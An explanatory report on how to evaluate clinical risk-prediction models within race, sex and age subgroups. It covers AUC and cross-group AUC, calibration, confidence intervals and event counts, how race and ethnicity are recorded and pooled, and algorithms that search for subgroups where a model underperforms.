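# Evaluating clinical risk models by race, sex and age: AUC, calibration error, loss and bootstrap confidence intervals

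## Risk models, test sets and the reason to look at subgroups

A clinical risk model is a formula or computer program that uses recorded facts about a patient to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as death in hospital. Doctors use these probabilities to decide who needs closer monitoring or more aggressive treatment. A model that is accurate on average can still be inaccurate for some kinds of patient, so evaluators also measure its performance within subgroups, which are sets of patients defined in advance by recorded attributes such as race, sex and age. Researchers call this disaggregated evaluation. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, describe it as common in machine learning for healthcare. They write that people often take a difference between subgroups as evidence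 of unfairness, but they think this inference is unreliable.

### What a risk model outputs

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical model, which estimates the chance of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. Its eight inputs include age, sex, a previous heart attack and Killip class, a four-level measure of how well the heart is pumping. The model multiplies the inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The weights come from the records of 2,188 patients, 135 of whom died. Newer models often replace the weighted sum with a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, but their output has the same form, so evaluators can use the same methods.

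Such an evaluation needs only three variables for each patient. The predicted risk, p, is the probability that the model outputs. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the patient had the outcome and 0 if not. The subgroup, A, is the group the patient belongs to. A patient with Y = 1 is called an event, even when the outcome is desirable, and the incidence is the share of patients who are events.

Nobody observes a patient's true risk. A patient with a predicted risk of death of 0.2 either dies or survives, and both outcomes are compatible with a correct prediction. Evaluators can therefore judge predicted probabilities only across many patients, which makes small subgroups hard to evaluate.

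A model's predicted probabilities should be accurate as well as correctly ranked, because doctors often act on a threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model used before surgery to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. A common recommendation is to perform the more extensive operation when that probability reaches 10%. If a woman's risk is really 15% and the model outputs 5%, it places her below the threshold when she should be above it.

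### Why evaluators hold out a test set

Developers fit a model by adjusting it until its predictions match the outcomes in a training set. A flexible model can also fit chance patterns in those records that will not recur in other patients, so its performance on the training set usually overstates how well it will perform on new patients. Evaluators therefore use a test set of patients whose records were not used to build the model. The simplest way to get one is to split the available patients at random before training and leave one part untouched until the model is finished.

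Choosing among several versions of a model is a kind of fitting too. For this reason Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance over patient subpopulations*, kept three portions of their hospital records out of training. They used the first to decide when to stop training and the second to pick the best version, and computed the performance they reported on the third. (Machine learning researchers call the second portion a validation set. Clinical statisticians use "validation" for the final evaluation itself, which can confuse anyone who reads both literatures.)

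A random split tests the model on patients from the same population as the training set. Van Calster and colleagues call this internal validation, and use "external validation" to mean testing on patients from a different place, period or setting. Riley and colleagues applied the heart-attack model to another 38,642 patients from the trial that supplied its training data. Of these, 2,716 (7.0%) died within 30 days.

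The test set also has to resemble the patients doctors will use the model on. Riley and colleagues give the example of UK Biobank, a large British research cohort that recruited only people aged 40 to 69. Testing a model on this cohort does not show how well it works for a patient of 30 or 80, even with subgroup analysis.

### How an average can hide a subgroup

Suppose a hospital tests a mortality model on 10,000 patients. The predictions are good for 9,000 of them, but the model underestimates risk by half for the other 1,000, who belong to one subgroup. The hospital can add up the predicted risks in a group to get the number of deaths the model predicts, then compare it with the number that occurred.

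| | Patients | Deaths implied by the model | Deaths observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 9,000 | 450 | 450 |
| Smaller group | 1,000 | 50 | 100 |
| All patients | 10,000 | 500 | 550 |

Over all patients, the average predicted risk is 5.0% and the incidence is 5.5%, a difference that few hospitals would worry about. In the smaller group, the average predicted risk is 5% but the incidence is 10%. If the model slightly overestimated deaths in the larger group, predicting 500, the predicted and actual totals would both be 550 and the overall comparison would show no error.

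The usual way of training a model makes this kind of result more likely. Training minimizes the average error over all patients, so a group of 9,000 counts nine times as much as a group of 1,000. If the groups differ in how their symptoms or test results relate to the outcome, the model will tend to fit the larger one better. Yates Coley, who led a study of models that predict suicide from health records, made a similar point in an account from the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute (2021), saying that current methods maximize performance over the whole population, and that accuracy in white patients, the largest subgroup, outweighs accuracy in smaller racial and ethnic groups.

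The neglected patients may not share a single obvious attribute. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) describes a search for groups in which prediction models perform unusually. The search found several groups whose observed risk exceeded their predicted risk, and most of the groups it identified combined three or more characteristics. Evaluating a model by race, sex and age separately could miss such a group, just as the overall average misses a racial one.

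### Three questions about the predictions

The invented example compared average risk with incidence, which is only one way to check a model. The metrics used most often in subgroup evaluations correspond to three questions:

- Does the model rank patients correctly, with higher predicted risks for those who go on to have the event than for those who do not? (AUC)
- Are its probabilities right, so that the event occurs in about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%? (calibration)
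- How good are the probabilities overall, given what happened to each patient? (log loss)

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women whose data had not been used to develop it, it had an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But there were 23% more malignant tumors than its probabilities implied, as Van Calster and colleagues report. The smaller group in the table could be a more extreme case. The model might rank those 1,000 patients very well while giving each of them half the probability it should, and an evaluator who looked only at AUC would miss the error.

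### The population value and the estimate

Each of these metrics has a population value and an estimate. The population value is the result an evaluator would get by testing the model on every patient of the relevant kind, including future ones. The estimate is the result from the patients who happen to be in the test set. A hospital wants to know the population value, because it will use the model on new patients, but only the estimate is available.

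In a small test set, a model's measured performance can be so far from its true performance that an evaluator could report a serious fault in a model that has none. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) showed this with a simulation in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*. They took a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, and generated artificial outcomes as if its probabilities were exactly right. They then drew 100 test sets of 100 patients, each with about 43 events, and estimated from each set how often patients at a given predicted risk deteriorated. At a predicted risk of 0.9, the estimates ranged from about 0.6 to 1. At predicted risks below 0.05, they ranged from about 0 to 0.3.

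Subgroups of 100 patients or fewer are common. *Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical test of a heart-disease model on a few thousand people who represent the United States population. Non-Hispanic African American men between 39 and 52 make up about 1.3% of that population, so the test set would probably include a few dozen at most.

### Confidence intervals and coverage

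Evaluators express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range around the estimate that they compute from the test set, usually by resampling its patients. If they drew many test sets from the same population and computed a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of those intervals should contain the population value. Nobody can tell from a single interval alone whether it contains that value.

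Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the population value. It can be lower than the stated level. If a procedure for computing 95% intervals has a coverage of 80%, one interval in five misses the population value instead of one in twenty, and readers will trust its results too much. Since hospitals cannot keep drawing fresh test sets, statisticians usually measure coverage by simulation. They construct a population with a known value, draw many samples and count how often the interval contains that value.

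The width of a confidence interval shows how precise an estimate from the test set is. For the heart-attack model, with its 2,716 deaths, Riley and colleagues report an AUC of 0.81 (95% interval 0.80 to 0.82). Subgroup estimates are often much less precise. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* reports that one opioid-use model had an AUC of 0.59 in White patients (interval 0.55 to 0.62) and 0.71 in Black patients (interval 0.59 to 0.82). The interval for Black patients includes values that would make the model barely useful and values that would make it fairly good, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

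A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which patients entered the test set. If a hospital records deaths less completely for one group than for another, the interval for that group may be narrow but centered on the wrong value.

### Why events matter more than patients

For most clinical outcomes, the number of events is a better guide to the reliability of a subgroup estimate than the number of patients. In a subgroup of 1,000 patients, five of whom died, an evaluator estimates the AUC by comparing the predicted risk of each patient who died with that of each survivor. This yields 4,975 comparisons, but they all involve the same five deaths. If one of those five had received the lowest predicted risk in the subgroup instead of the highest, the estimated AUC would drop by 0.2. Adding a thousand survivors would do little to make the estimate more precise.

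Chance can also make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. In a subgroup of 1,000 patients with a true average risk of 1%, such a model predicts ten deaths. Seven or thirteen could easily occur by chance, which would put the observed incidence 30% below or above the prediction.

The hospital mortality model that Pfohl and colleagues tested shows the effect in real data. Its estimated AUC was 0.73 both in patients aged 18 to 29 and in those aged 75 to 89. The full cohort, from which the test set came, included 24,638 of the younger patients and 35,206 of the older ones. The incidence of death was 0.69% in the younger group and 4.08% in the older, or about 170 deaths against about 1,436. The 95% interval ran from 0.64 to 0.80 for the younger group and from 0.70 to 0.75 for the older, so it was 3.2 times as wide for the younger. Uncertainty generally shrinks with the square root of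 the amount of data, so we would expect a ratio of about 1.2 from the number of patients and about 2.9 from the number of deaths.

*Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025), a simulation study of suicide-attempt prediction, varied the number of events and the event rate to separate their effects. The AUC's bias, variability and confidence interval coverage all depended on the number of events, and a low event rate did not itself make them worse. Bias was close to zero with 1,000 events. This is not a minimum for test sets, because the simulation also varied the training data, and a model trained on few events has problems of its own.

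The number of events needed depends on the model and on the precision the evaluator wants. Riley and colleagues cite rules of thumb of at least 100 events and 100 non-events for estimating AUC, and 200 of each for a calibration curve, but they regard these as starting points only. For the covid-19 model, they calculated that a precise check of calibration needed 949 patients with 408 events. Even the minimum of 100 events is hard to meet in every subgroup. It requires about 1,400 patients at the 7.0% incidence of the heart-attack data, and about 14,500 at the 0.69% incidence among the youngest hospital patients.

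## Choosing the subgroups: race, sex, age and their combinations

How evaluators group patients determines how many events each subgroup contains and how similar its members are. Evaluators can group patients by characteristics such as race even if the model does not use them as inputs, as long as the test set records them.

Pfohl and colleagues are a useful example because they set out their rules in full. Their main cohort, the source of the mortality results in the previous section, has 212,140 adults who stayed at Stanford's hospitals.

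### How hospitals record race and ethnicity

American hospitals usually record race and ethnicity in separate fields, where ethnicity means whether the patient is Hispanic or Latino. Ideally both fields hold the patient's own answer, but sometimes a clerk fills them in by looking at the patient. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* links this practice and other unstandardized methods to undercounts of some groups, overcounts of others and overuse of the category "other".

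Researchers measure these errors by asking people directly. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* (Freed, Bogan and colleagues, 2024) compared children's records with their parents' answers for 4,333 participants. The recorded race matched exactly for 41% of children in the worst of three health systems and 78% in the best. Ethnicity matched for 65% to 95%. Errors were less common in *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data*, a survey of 117 patients at one academic medical center, where 13% gave a different race from the one on record and 6% gave a different ethnicity.

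Records also miss members of a group at a higher rate than they wrongly include other patients. In a comparison by Klinger and colleagues, which *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites, records identified 70.9% of the patients who called themselves Black and were right for 98.8% of those who did not. Suppose a test set of 10,000 patients has these error rates and includes 1,000 Black patients. The subgroup labeled Black will contain 709 Black patients and 108 others, and the remaining 291 Black patients will be in other subgroups. If the model underestimates risk by 4 percentage points for Black patients and is accurate for everyone else, the evaluator will measure a gap of about 3.3 points between the labeled subgroup and the remaining patients, assuming the recording errors are unrelated to risk. The problem is much worse for smaller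 groups. With the same error rates and test set size, the subgroup for a group of 100 patients would contain 71 correct members and 119 incorrect ones.

Hospitals also use different lists of categories. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) describes an attempt to combine records from 56 American institutions, which used ten reporting schemes. Many entries were missing, particularly for Hispanic patients. Other studies found that a patient's recorded race can change over time, so an evaluator also needs a rule for which entry to use.

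### Merging race and ethnicity into one variable

At Stanford, Pfohl and colleagues put every patient with a recorded ethnicity of "Hispanic or Latino" into one group, whatever their race, and grouped everyone else by recorded race. The five racial categories came from the federal Office of Management and Budget: White, Black, Asian, Pacific Islander (which includes Native Hawaiian), and American Indian or Alaska Native.

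This gives a single variable that puts each patient in one group. A Black Hispanic patient counts only as Hispanic, so the evaluation cannot show whether the model works differently for Black Hispanic and white Hispanic patients. A Hispanic patient whose ethnicity field is blank is counted by race.

An evaluator could avoid the merger by analyzing race and ethnicity separately, or by crossing them to get groups such as Black Hispanic. Crossing needs a lot of data, and *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023), which evaluated a covid-19 risk model, had too few patients to do it and treated Hispanic patients as a separate group. The study drew on another 8,449 patients from the same health system, but only 1% of them, about 84 people, were American Indian or Alaska Native.

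### What goes into "Other"

Some of the Stanford categories were too small to analyze, so Pfohl and colleagues pooled them with patients whose race was unclear. The resulting "Other" group had about 24,600 patients.

| Recorded category | Patients | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 502 | 2.6% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 2,407 | 2.4% |
| Other or no matching category | 14,789 | 2.3% |
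| Declined to state | 1,587 | 0.9% |
| Unknown | 5,348 | 5.7% |

In the group as a whole, 2.9% of patients died, compared with 1.9% to 2.2% in the four other race and ethnicity groups. Nearly all of the excess comes from patients of unknown race, who make up 22% of the group and 42% of its deaths. Without them, the group's death rate would be 2.2%. This may be because staff had no chance to ask the sickest patients their race.

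A result for "Other" is therefore hard to use. If the model did badly on this group, the hospital would not know whether it was failing for Pacific Islanders or for patients who arrived too ill to answer questions. A good result would not show that the model works for American Indian patients, who are 2% of the group.

Researchers still pool categories because some groups are very small. About 13 of the 502 American Indian or Alaska Native patients died. Pfohl and colleagues used a quarter of their data as the test set, so we would expect it to include about three of those deaths, far too few for any of the metrics in this report.

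"Other" can also mean different things in different databases. In MIMIC-III, which covers intensive care patients at one Boston hospital, the same researchers' "Other" group included Asian and Hispanic patients. Mortality was 8.1% among its 679 Hispanic patients and 20.3% among its 2,186 patients of unknown race. Comparing a model's performance for "Other" patients at Stanford and in Boston would make little sense.

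Evaluators can reduce this problem by keeping "unknown" and "declined" separate from the small named groups. They can also publish the size and incidence of every category they pool, as Pfohl and colleagues did.

### Differences within the large categories

Broad race categories can also hide differences in performance. American records typically code both Indian and Chinese patients as "Asian", for example. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) divided patients from 418,000 emergency department visits into 26 finer groups and evaluated five risk scores on three outcomes. Performance differed meaningfully between the finer groups, and according to Medical Xpress (2023), the differences within a broad category were often larger than those between broad categories.

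Finer categories soon lead to the same shortage of data. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) split Asian and Pacific Islander people into more than ten groups, including Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian. It kept only groups with at least 300 people, including at least 30 with the outcome and 30 without it. The minimum of 30 people with the outcome is well below the rule of thumb of 100 events for estimating an AUC.

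### Sex

Pfohl and colleagues compared patients recorded as female with patients recorded as male. They left everyone else out of this comparison but kept them in the analyses by race and age. This affected only eight people at Stanford. The choice would matter more in a hospital with many blank entries for sex, where removing those patients from the whole study would also change the race and age results.

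Evaluators should also check whether the field records sex or gender identity. Databases do not always distinguish the two, and a column named "gender" may hold the patient's sex.

### Age bands

Age is continuous, so the evaluator has to choose where to divide it into bands. Pfohl and colleagues used six. The last column below shows the expected number of deaths in a test set containing a quarter of the patients.

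| Age | Patients | Died in hospital | Expected deaths in test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 24,638 | 0.69% | 43 |
| 30–44 | 47,177 | 0.61% | 72 |
| 45–54 | 28,847 | 1.79% | 129 |
| 55–64 | 37,717 | 2.51% | 237 |
| 65–74 | 38,555 | 2.91% | 280 |
| 75–89 | 35,206 | 4.08% | 359 |

The band from 30 to 44 has the most patients but the second-fewest deaths. Merging the two youngest bands would give one band with about 115 deaths, but it would put 18-year-olds and 44-year-olds in the same group.

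If a model overestimates risk at age 76 and underestimates it at 88, the errors can cancel out within a wide age band. A wide band can also raise the model's AUC, because differences in age make it easier to rank older patients above younger ones. Narrow bands reduce both problems but contain fewer events. Cutting a band in half makes the confidence intervals about 40% wider.

Ideally, the age cutoffs match ages that matter for treatment, such as the age at which a screening program begins. Evaluators should fix them before seeing the results, because trying several cutoffs and keeping those that show the largest gap between groups exaggerates that gap. These six bands include every patient in the Stanford cohort, so the evaluation did not test performance in people aged 90 or over.

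### Combinations of attributes

A model might do well for women and for Black patients but badly for Black women. Testing for this requires evaluating the model on each combination of attributes, and the groups shrink quickly. Five race and ethnicity groups, two sexes and six age bands make 60 combinations. If the three attributes were unrelated in the Stanford test set, it would contain about 100 Black men aged 18 to 29, and we would expect fewer than one of them to die.

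Small subgroups gain events slowly as a test set grows. Non-Hispanic Black men aged 39 to 52 make up about 1.3% of the US population. For an outcome with an incidence of 7%, a representative test set would need about 110,000 people to include 100 events in that group.

Pfohl and colleagues analyzed one attribute at a time and acknowledged that this could hide differences between combinations of attributes. Miller and colleagues propose a way to improve estimates for small groups by borrowing information from similar ones. They fit a second statistical model, which they call an evaluation model, to the whole test set. It describes how the risk model's scores are distributed among patients with and without the outcome, depending on age, race and other characteristics. The estimate for Black men aged 39 to 52 can then draw on data from white men of the same age and from younger Black men. The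 researchers simulate many scores for the group from the evaluation model and compute the AUC from those.

In their tests, this gave more accurate estimates for small groups than using each group's own patients alone. But the method relies on the groups being similar in the way the evaluation model assumes. If the risk model fails in one small group for a reason specific to that group, borrowing will pull the group's estimate toward those of similar groups in which the risk model works better. Miller and colleagues therefore check the evaluation model against data it was not fitted to, and recommend using the ordinary estimates if it fits poorly.

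### One record per patient

Many patients go to hospital more than once, so Pfohl and colleagues picked one admission at random for each Stanford patient. Otherwise a person with ten admissions would count ten times, although those admissions provide less information than ten admissions from different people. A patient's admissions could also be split between the training and test sets, which can make the model look better than it is.

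Picking one admission per patient at random leaves some deaths out of the data, because patients can die in hospital only during their last admission. If someone had five admissions and died during the fifth, the death has a one in five chance of being included. Subgroups with more repeat admissions lose more of their deaths this way. An evaluator who wants to know how the model performs across all admissions can keep them all, but then has to account for repeat admissions when computing confidence intervals.

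### Subgroups found by search

The evaluator can choose the subgroups in advance or use an algorithm to search the test set for groups in which the model performs unusually well or badly. Two methods from 2026 search this way.

Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, introduce the "unfairness tree", which repeatedly splits the patients in two. For a model that predicts death, the basic procedure is:

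1. Take one characteristic, such as age, and sort the patients by it. At each age, compute the share of all observed deaths, and the share of all predicted deaths, that occur at or below that age. Record the largest gap between the two shares. If patients up to 60 account for 20% of observed deaths but 30% of predicted deaths, the gap at 60 is 10 percentage points.
2. Find out how large a gap chance would produce. To do this, shuffle the outcomes and predictions among the patients 500 times, keeping each patient's outcome and prediction together, and recompute the gap each time.
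3. Repeat this for every characteristic and choose the one whose gap is hardest to explain by chance. If none is statistically significant after a correction for the number of characteristics, stop.
4. Split the patients at the value with the largest gap, then start again within each half, up to five levels deep.

Because the method compares shares, it detects differences between groups but not errors that affect everyone equally. For example, it would show no gap if a model halved every patient's predicted risk.

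Treatment complicates the comparison. If doctors treat the patients with the highest predicted risks and the treatment works, fewer of them will die than the model predicted, even if its predictions were right for untreated patients. Neher and Wolfson therefore replace the observed outcomes with estimates of what would have happened under a reference treatment. Those estimates depend on assumptions, including that the data include every factor that influenced both treatment and outcome.

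In simulations with 1,000 patients and no real differences, the tree split 4.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. It detected large differences in calibration 94% of the time. When the differences were small, it identified the responsible characteristics only 6% of the time. A tree without splits is therefore weak evidence that a model performs equally well for everyone.

The researchers also applied the method to six models that predict death after a heart attack. For one of them, the tree found 5,013 patients whose risk the model substantially underestimated. These patients lived outside the United States, had waited longer for treatment and had no previous cardiovascular disease.

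Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues (2026), in *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional*, compute a separate AUC for each patient without first splitting the patients into subgroups. Their method, LOCATOR, gives more weight to patients who are similar to that patient. The distance d between two patients is the average of their differences over all recorded characteristics, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. A patient at distance d gets a weight of (1 − d)<sup>15</sup>, which is 0.21 at a distance of 0.1 but less than 0.005 at 0.3. To get the local AUC, LOCATOR pairs patients who had the event with patients who did not, and takes the weighted share of pairs that the risk model ranks correctly.

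LOCATOR then trains a machine learning model to predict the local AUC from patients' characteristics. It applies this model to held-out patients, splits them at the median prediction into low- and high-performance halves, and computes an ordinary AUC in each.

This only partly avoids the loss of statistical power that comes from dividing the data, although Ren and colleagues say that it avoids the loss. The weights fall so steeply that each local AUC still depends mostly on a limited number of similar patients. A low local AUC does not prove that the model is wrong. In one of their simulations, a single model was correct for everyone, but LOCATOR still found an AUC of 0.69 in one half of the patients and 0.88 in the other. Patients in the first half had intermediate values of the main predictor, which made it hard to tell events from non-events.

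### Why searched subgroups need fresh data

A search picks out the groups with the most extreme results, and some of those results are extreme by chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model predicts ten deaths in each of 60 groups of 1,000 patients. At least one group will probably have 18 or more deaths. An evaluator who looked only at that group would conclude that the model badly underestimates that group's risk, but the expected number of deaths among 1,000 new patients from the same group would still be ten.

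The remedy is to define the subgroup in one set of patients and measure performance in another. Neher and Wolfson used 20% of their 30,510 heart-attack patients to fit the models, 60% to search for subgroups and the last 20% to check the findings. They call the estimates from the search data "discovery-stage". Many of the patterns reappeared in the final 20%, and ignoring groups of fewer than 50 patients made the results more stable.

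Ren and colleagues defined their subgroups for PREVENT, an American model of cardiovascular risk, using 70% of 17,748 participants in a national health survey. They then tested the same definitions on the remaining 30% and on 355,122 people in UK Biobank. In the survey test, the AUC was 0.88 for the high-performance half. The paper gives both 0.78 and 0.73 for the low-performance half, but only 0.73 lies within the reported confidence interval of 0.69 to 0.77. In UK Biobank, the AUCs were 0.76 and 0.71, a difference in the same direction but of only 0.05, compared with at least 0.10 in the survey. Differences between the two populations may explain part of the decrease.

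Searching for subgroups works best as a supplement to choosing them in advance. Evaluators should choose race, sex and age subgroups in advance because there are known health inequalities between these groups, and they should report the results whether or not they find a gap.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for articles about clinical prediction models. In *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) ask researchers to report performance with confidence intervals for all patients and for key subgroups, such as those defined by sex or ethnicity. They also ask researchers to describe known health inequalities in the population, and to say whether they prepared the data and assessed the outcome the same way for each group. If the data contain several records per person, developers should confirm that nobody appears in both the training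 set and the test set.

Riley and colleagues give similar but softer advice in the BMJ, where they say evaluators should "ideally" examine performance in key subgroups as part of checking a model's fairness.

The checklist does not specify which subgroups to use or how large they must be. It includes an item for developers to explain any merging of categories among a model's inputs, but no such item for evaluation subgroups. An article could therefore follow the checklist and still report a single AUC for "Other" without defining that group.

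## AUC within a subgroup

A risk model's AUC within a subgroup is the probability that a randomly chosen member who had the event has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen member who did not. AUC measures discrimination, which is how well a model separates patients with the event from those without it. Many medical papers call AUC the c-statistic.

AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve is the ROC curve. As the threshold for calling a patient high-risk moves from 1 down to 0, the ROC curve plots the share of events above the threshold against the share of non-events above it. The area under this curve equals the probability just described.

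### Counting pairs

With p, Y and A as before, Miller and colleagues write the AUC for a subgroup a as a conditional probability:

AUC(a) = P(p<sub>i</sub> > p<sub>j</sub> | Y<sub>i</sub> = 1, Y<sub>j</sub> = 0, A<sub>i</sub> = A<sub>j</sub> = a)

To estimate the AUC within a subgroup, an evaluator pairs every patient in the subgroup who had the event with every patient in it who did not, and counts the pairs in which the patient who had the event has the higher predicted risk. A tie counts as half. This count is the Mann-Whitney U statistic, and dividing it by the number of pairs gives the AUC.

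Suppose a subgroup has five patients. The two events had predicted risks of 0.30 and 0.12, and the three non-events had predicted risks of 0.20, 0.08 and 0.05. That makes six pairs:

| | Non-event at 0.20 | Non-event at 0.08 | Non-event at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event at 0.30 | Right | Right | Right |
| Event at 0.12 | Wrong | Right | Right |

The model ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

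AUC does not depend directly on the incidence of the outcome. If the subgroup had twice as many non-events with the same distribution of predicted risks, the number of correct pairs and the total number of pairs would both double, leaving AUC unchanged. This makes AUC convenient for comparing subgroups with different incidences. But because it uses only the order of predictions within pairs from the same subgroup, it misses errors in ranking patients from different subgroups and predicted risks that are too high or too low.

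### Ranking patients from different subgroups

Consider four patients in two subgroups:

| | Predicted risk of the event | Predicted risk of the non-event | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Subgroup B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |

The model ranks patients perfectly within each subgroup. But if the hospital can monitor only two of the four patients, it will choose both from subgroup A and leave out the patient in subgroup B who goes on to have the event. The pooled AUC, computed on all four patients, reflects this error. There are four pairs of one patient who has the event and one who doesn't. The model ranks three of them correctly but places B's event below A's non-event, so the pooled AUC is 0.75.

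*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) introduced a measure for such pairs, the cross-group AUC (xAUC). It is the probability that an event from one subgroup has a higher predicted risk than a non-event from another. Its value depends on which subgroup the event comes from. In the example, xAUC(A, B) is 1 because A's event has a higher predicted risk than B's non-event, while xAUC(B, A) is 0 because B's event has a lower predicted risk than A's non-event.

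Kallus and Zhou show that the pooled AUC is a weighted average of the within-group AUCs and xAUCs. Each weight is the first subgroup's share of all events multiplied by the second subgroup's share of all non-events. Here every weight is one quarter, so the pooled AUC is again (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75.

The weights are also why the pooled AUC is nearly useless for checking a small subgroup. If a subgroup has 10% of the events and 10% of the non-events, pairs within it make up 1% of all pairs. If its AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.50 and nothing else changed, the pooled AUC would drop by only 0.003.

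Kallus and Zhou tried the measure on data from the Framingham study, an American study of heart disease. They fitted a model of ten-year coronary heart disease risk to 70% of 4,658 participants and tested it on the rest, repeating the split 50 times. The AUC was 0.768 for both women and men. The model scored a man who developed heart disease above a woman who did not 79.5% of the time, but it scored a woman who developed it above a man who did not only 73.7% of the time. If a clinic offered preventive care to the patients with the highest scores, women who needed it would be more likely to lose their place to men who did not than the reverse.

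A model can produce such a gap even if it gives every patient exactly the right probability, and closing the gap would then mean giving some patients the wrong one. Suppose half the patients in one group have a true risk of 40% and half have a true risk of 20%. In a healthier group, half have a risk of 20% and half a risk of 10%. A model that gives all these patients their true risk will have an AUC of about 0.62 in the first group and 0.60 in the second. Its xAUC will be 0.92 when patients who have the event in the sicker group are compared with patients who don't in the healthier group, and 0.19 when the groups are swapped.

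Kallus and Zhou acknowledge this limitation. They write that when the groups differ in incidence, treating an xAUC gap as unfair assumes that people drawn at random from each group should face similar risks of being misranked. They also tested how much the scores would have to change to remove the gap. For the Framingham model, rescaling one sex's scores brought the two xAUCs to 0.761 and 0.758. The rescaling kept the order of patients within each sex, so the within-sex AUCs stayed the same, and an evaluator could not use them to tell the original scores from the rescaled ones.

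Whether ranking between subgroups matters depends on how doctors use the model. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) recommends averaging within-group AUCs when the rankings will be used only inside each group, and the pooled AUC when one score ranks everybody. For example, the average suits a children's ward and an adult ward that each rank their own patients, while the pooled AUC suits a hospital that assigns intensive care beds from a single list. The choice can reverse a comparison between two models, because one model can have the higher AUC in every subgroup and still have the lower pooled AUC if it ranks patients from different subgroups badly.

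### One number per subgroup

With two subgroups there are two xAUCs to report, but with five there are 20, plus five within-group AUCs. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose a single number for each subgroup, the group-level AUC (gAUC). It is the share of pairs the model ranks correctly, counting only pairs with at least one patient in the subgroup.

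Combining the pairs in this way can reveal a ranking problem between the subgroups but not which subgroup's patients it disadvantages. In the four-patient example, three pairs involve subgroup A and three involve subgroup B. Both sets include the one wrongly ranked pair, so both subgroups have a gAUC of 2/3. Wang and colleagues accept this symmetry in exchange for a simpler measure.

Wang and colleagues applied the metric to the PREVENT model of cardiovascular risk, using health records from 166,088 people, of whom 2,934 developed atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease. They analyzed the outcome with both the AUC, which treats it as yes or no, and the concordance index, which also uses timing. The concordance index measures how often people who had the event earlier had higher predicted risks than people who had it later or were still free of it. They defined a group-level version of this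 index in the same way as gAUC.

| | AUC within group | Group-level AUC | Concordance within group | Group-level concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.840 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.781 | 0.710 | 0.779 | 0.841 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.777 | 0.785 | 0.789 | 0.775 |
| Public insurance | 0.676 | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.630 |

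PREVENT's within-group AUC is almost the same for Black, White and Asian people, and for the two ethnicity groups. The group-level measures differ much more, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that within-group AUC does not reveal disparities.

In the table, PREVENT's group-level AUC is lowest for Asian and Hispanic people and highest for people with public insurance, but these extremes are reversed for group-level concordance. The two within-group measures agree closely, so the reversal must come from the pairs that mix groups. Wang and colleagues describe the AUC results as "related but not identical" to the concordance results, which understates the difference. Both group-level measures use the same predictions for the same people, and until somebody explains why they disagree, neither is good evidence that PREVENT ranks a particular group badly.

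To check ranking between groups, it is better to report both xAUCs for each important pair of groups, alongside the incidence in each group. Readers can then see how often the model ranks cases in one group above non-cases in the other, and judge whether a difference in true risk could explain any gap between the two xAUCs.

### The level of the probabilities

AUC also doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are too high or too low. Halving every predicted risk in the five-patient example would leave the AUC at 5/6. A model can therefore be badly calibrated for a subgroup and still have a high AUC there.

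This seems to have happened with APACHE IV, a score that uses measurements from the first 24 hours of intensive care to estimate a patient's probability of dying in hospital. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examined it in the freely available part of eICU, a database of intensive care stays across the United States. The AUC was noticeably better for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but the probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for Caucasian patients.

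The free sample included too few deaths among African American patients to support a firm conclusion, since about one patient in ten was African American and about one in ten died. Flores and colleagues drew confidence intervals and wrote that "we can't really conclude anything" from the sample. In the full database, they found the same pattern, but much weaker.

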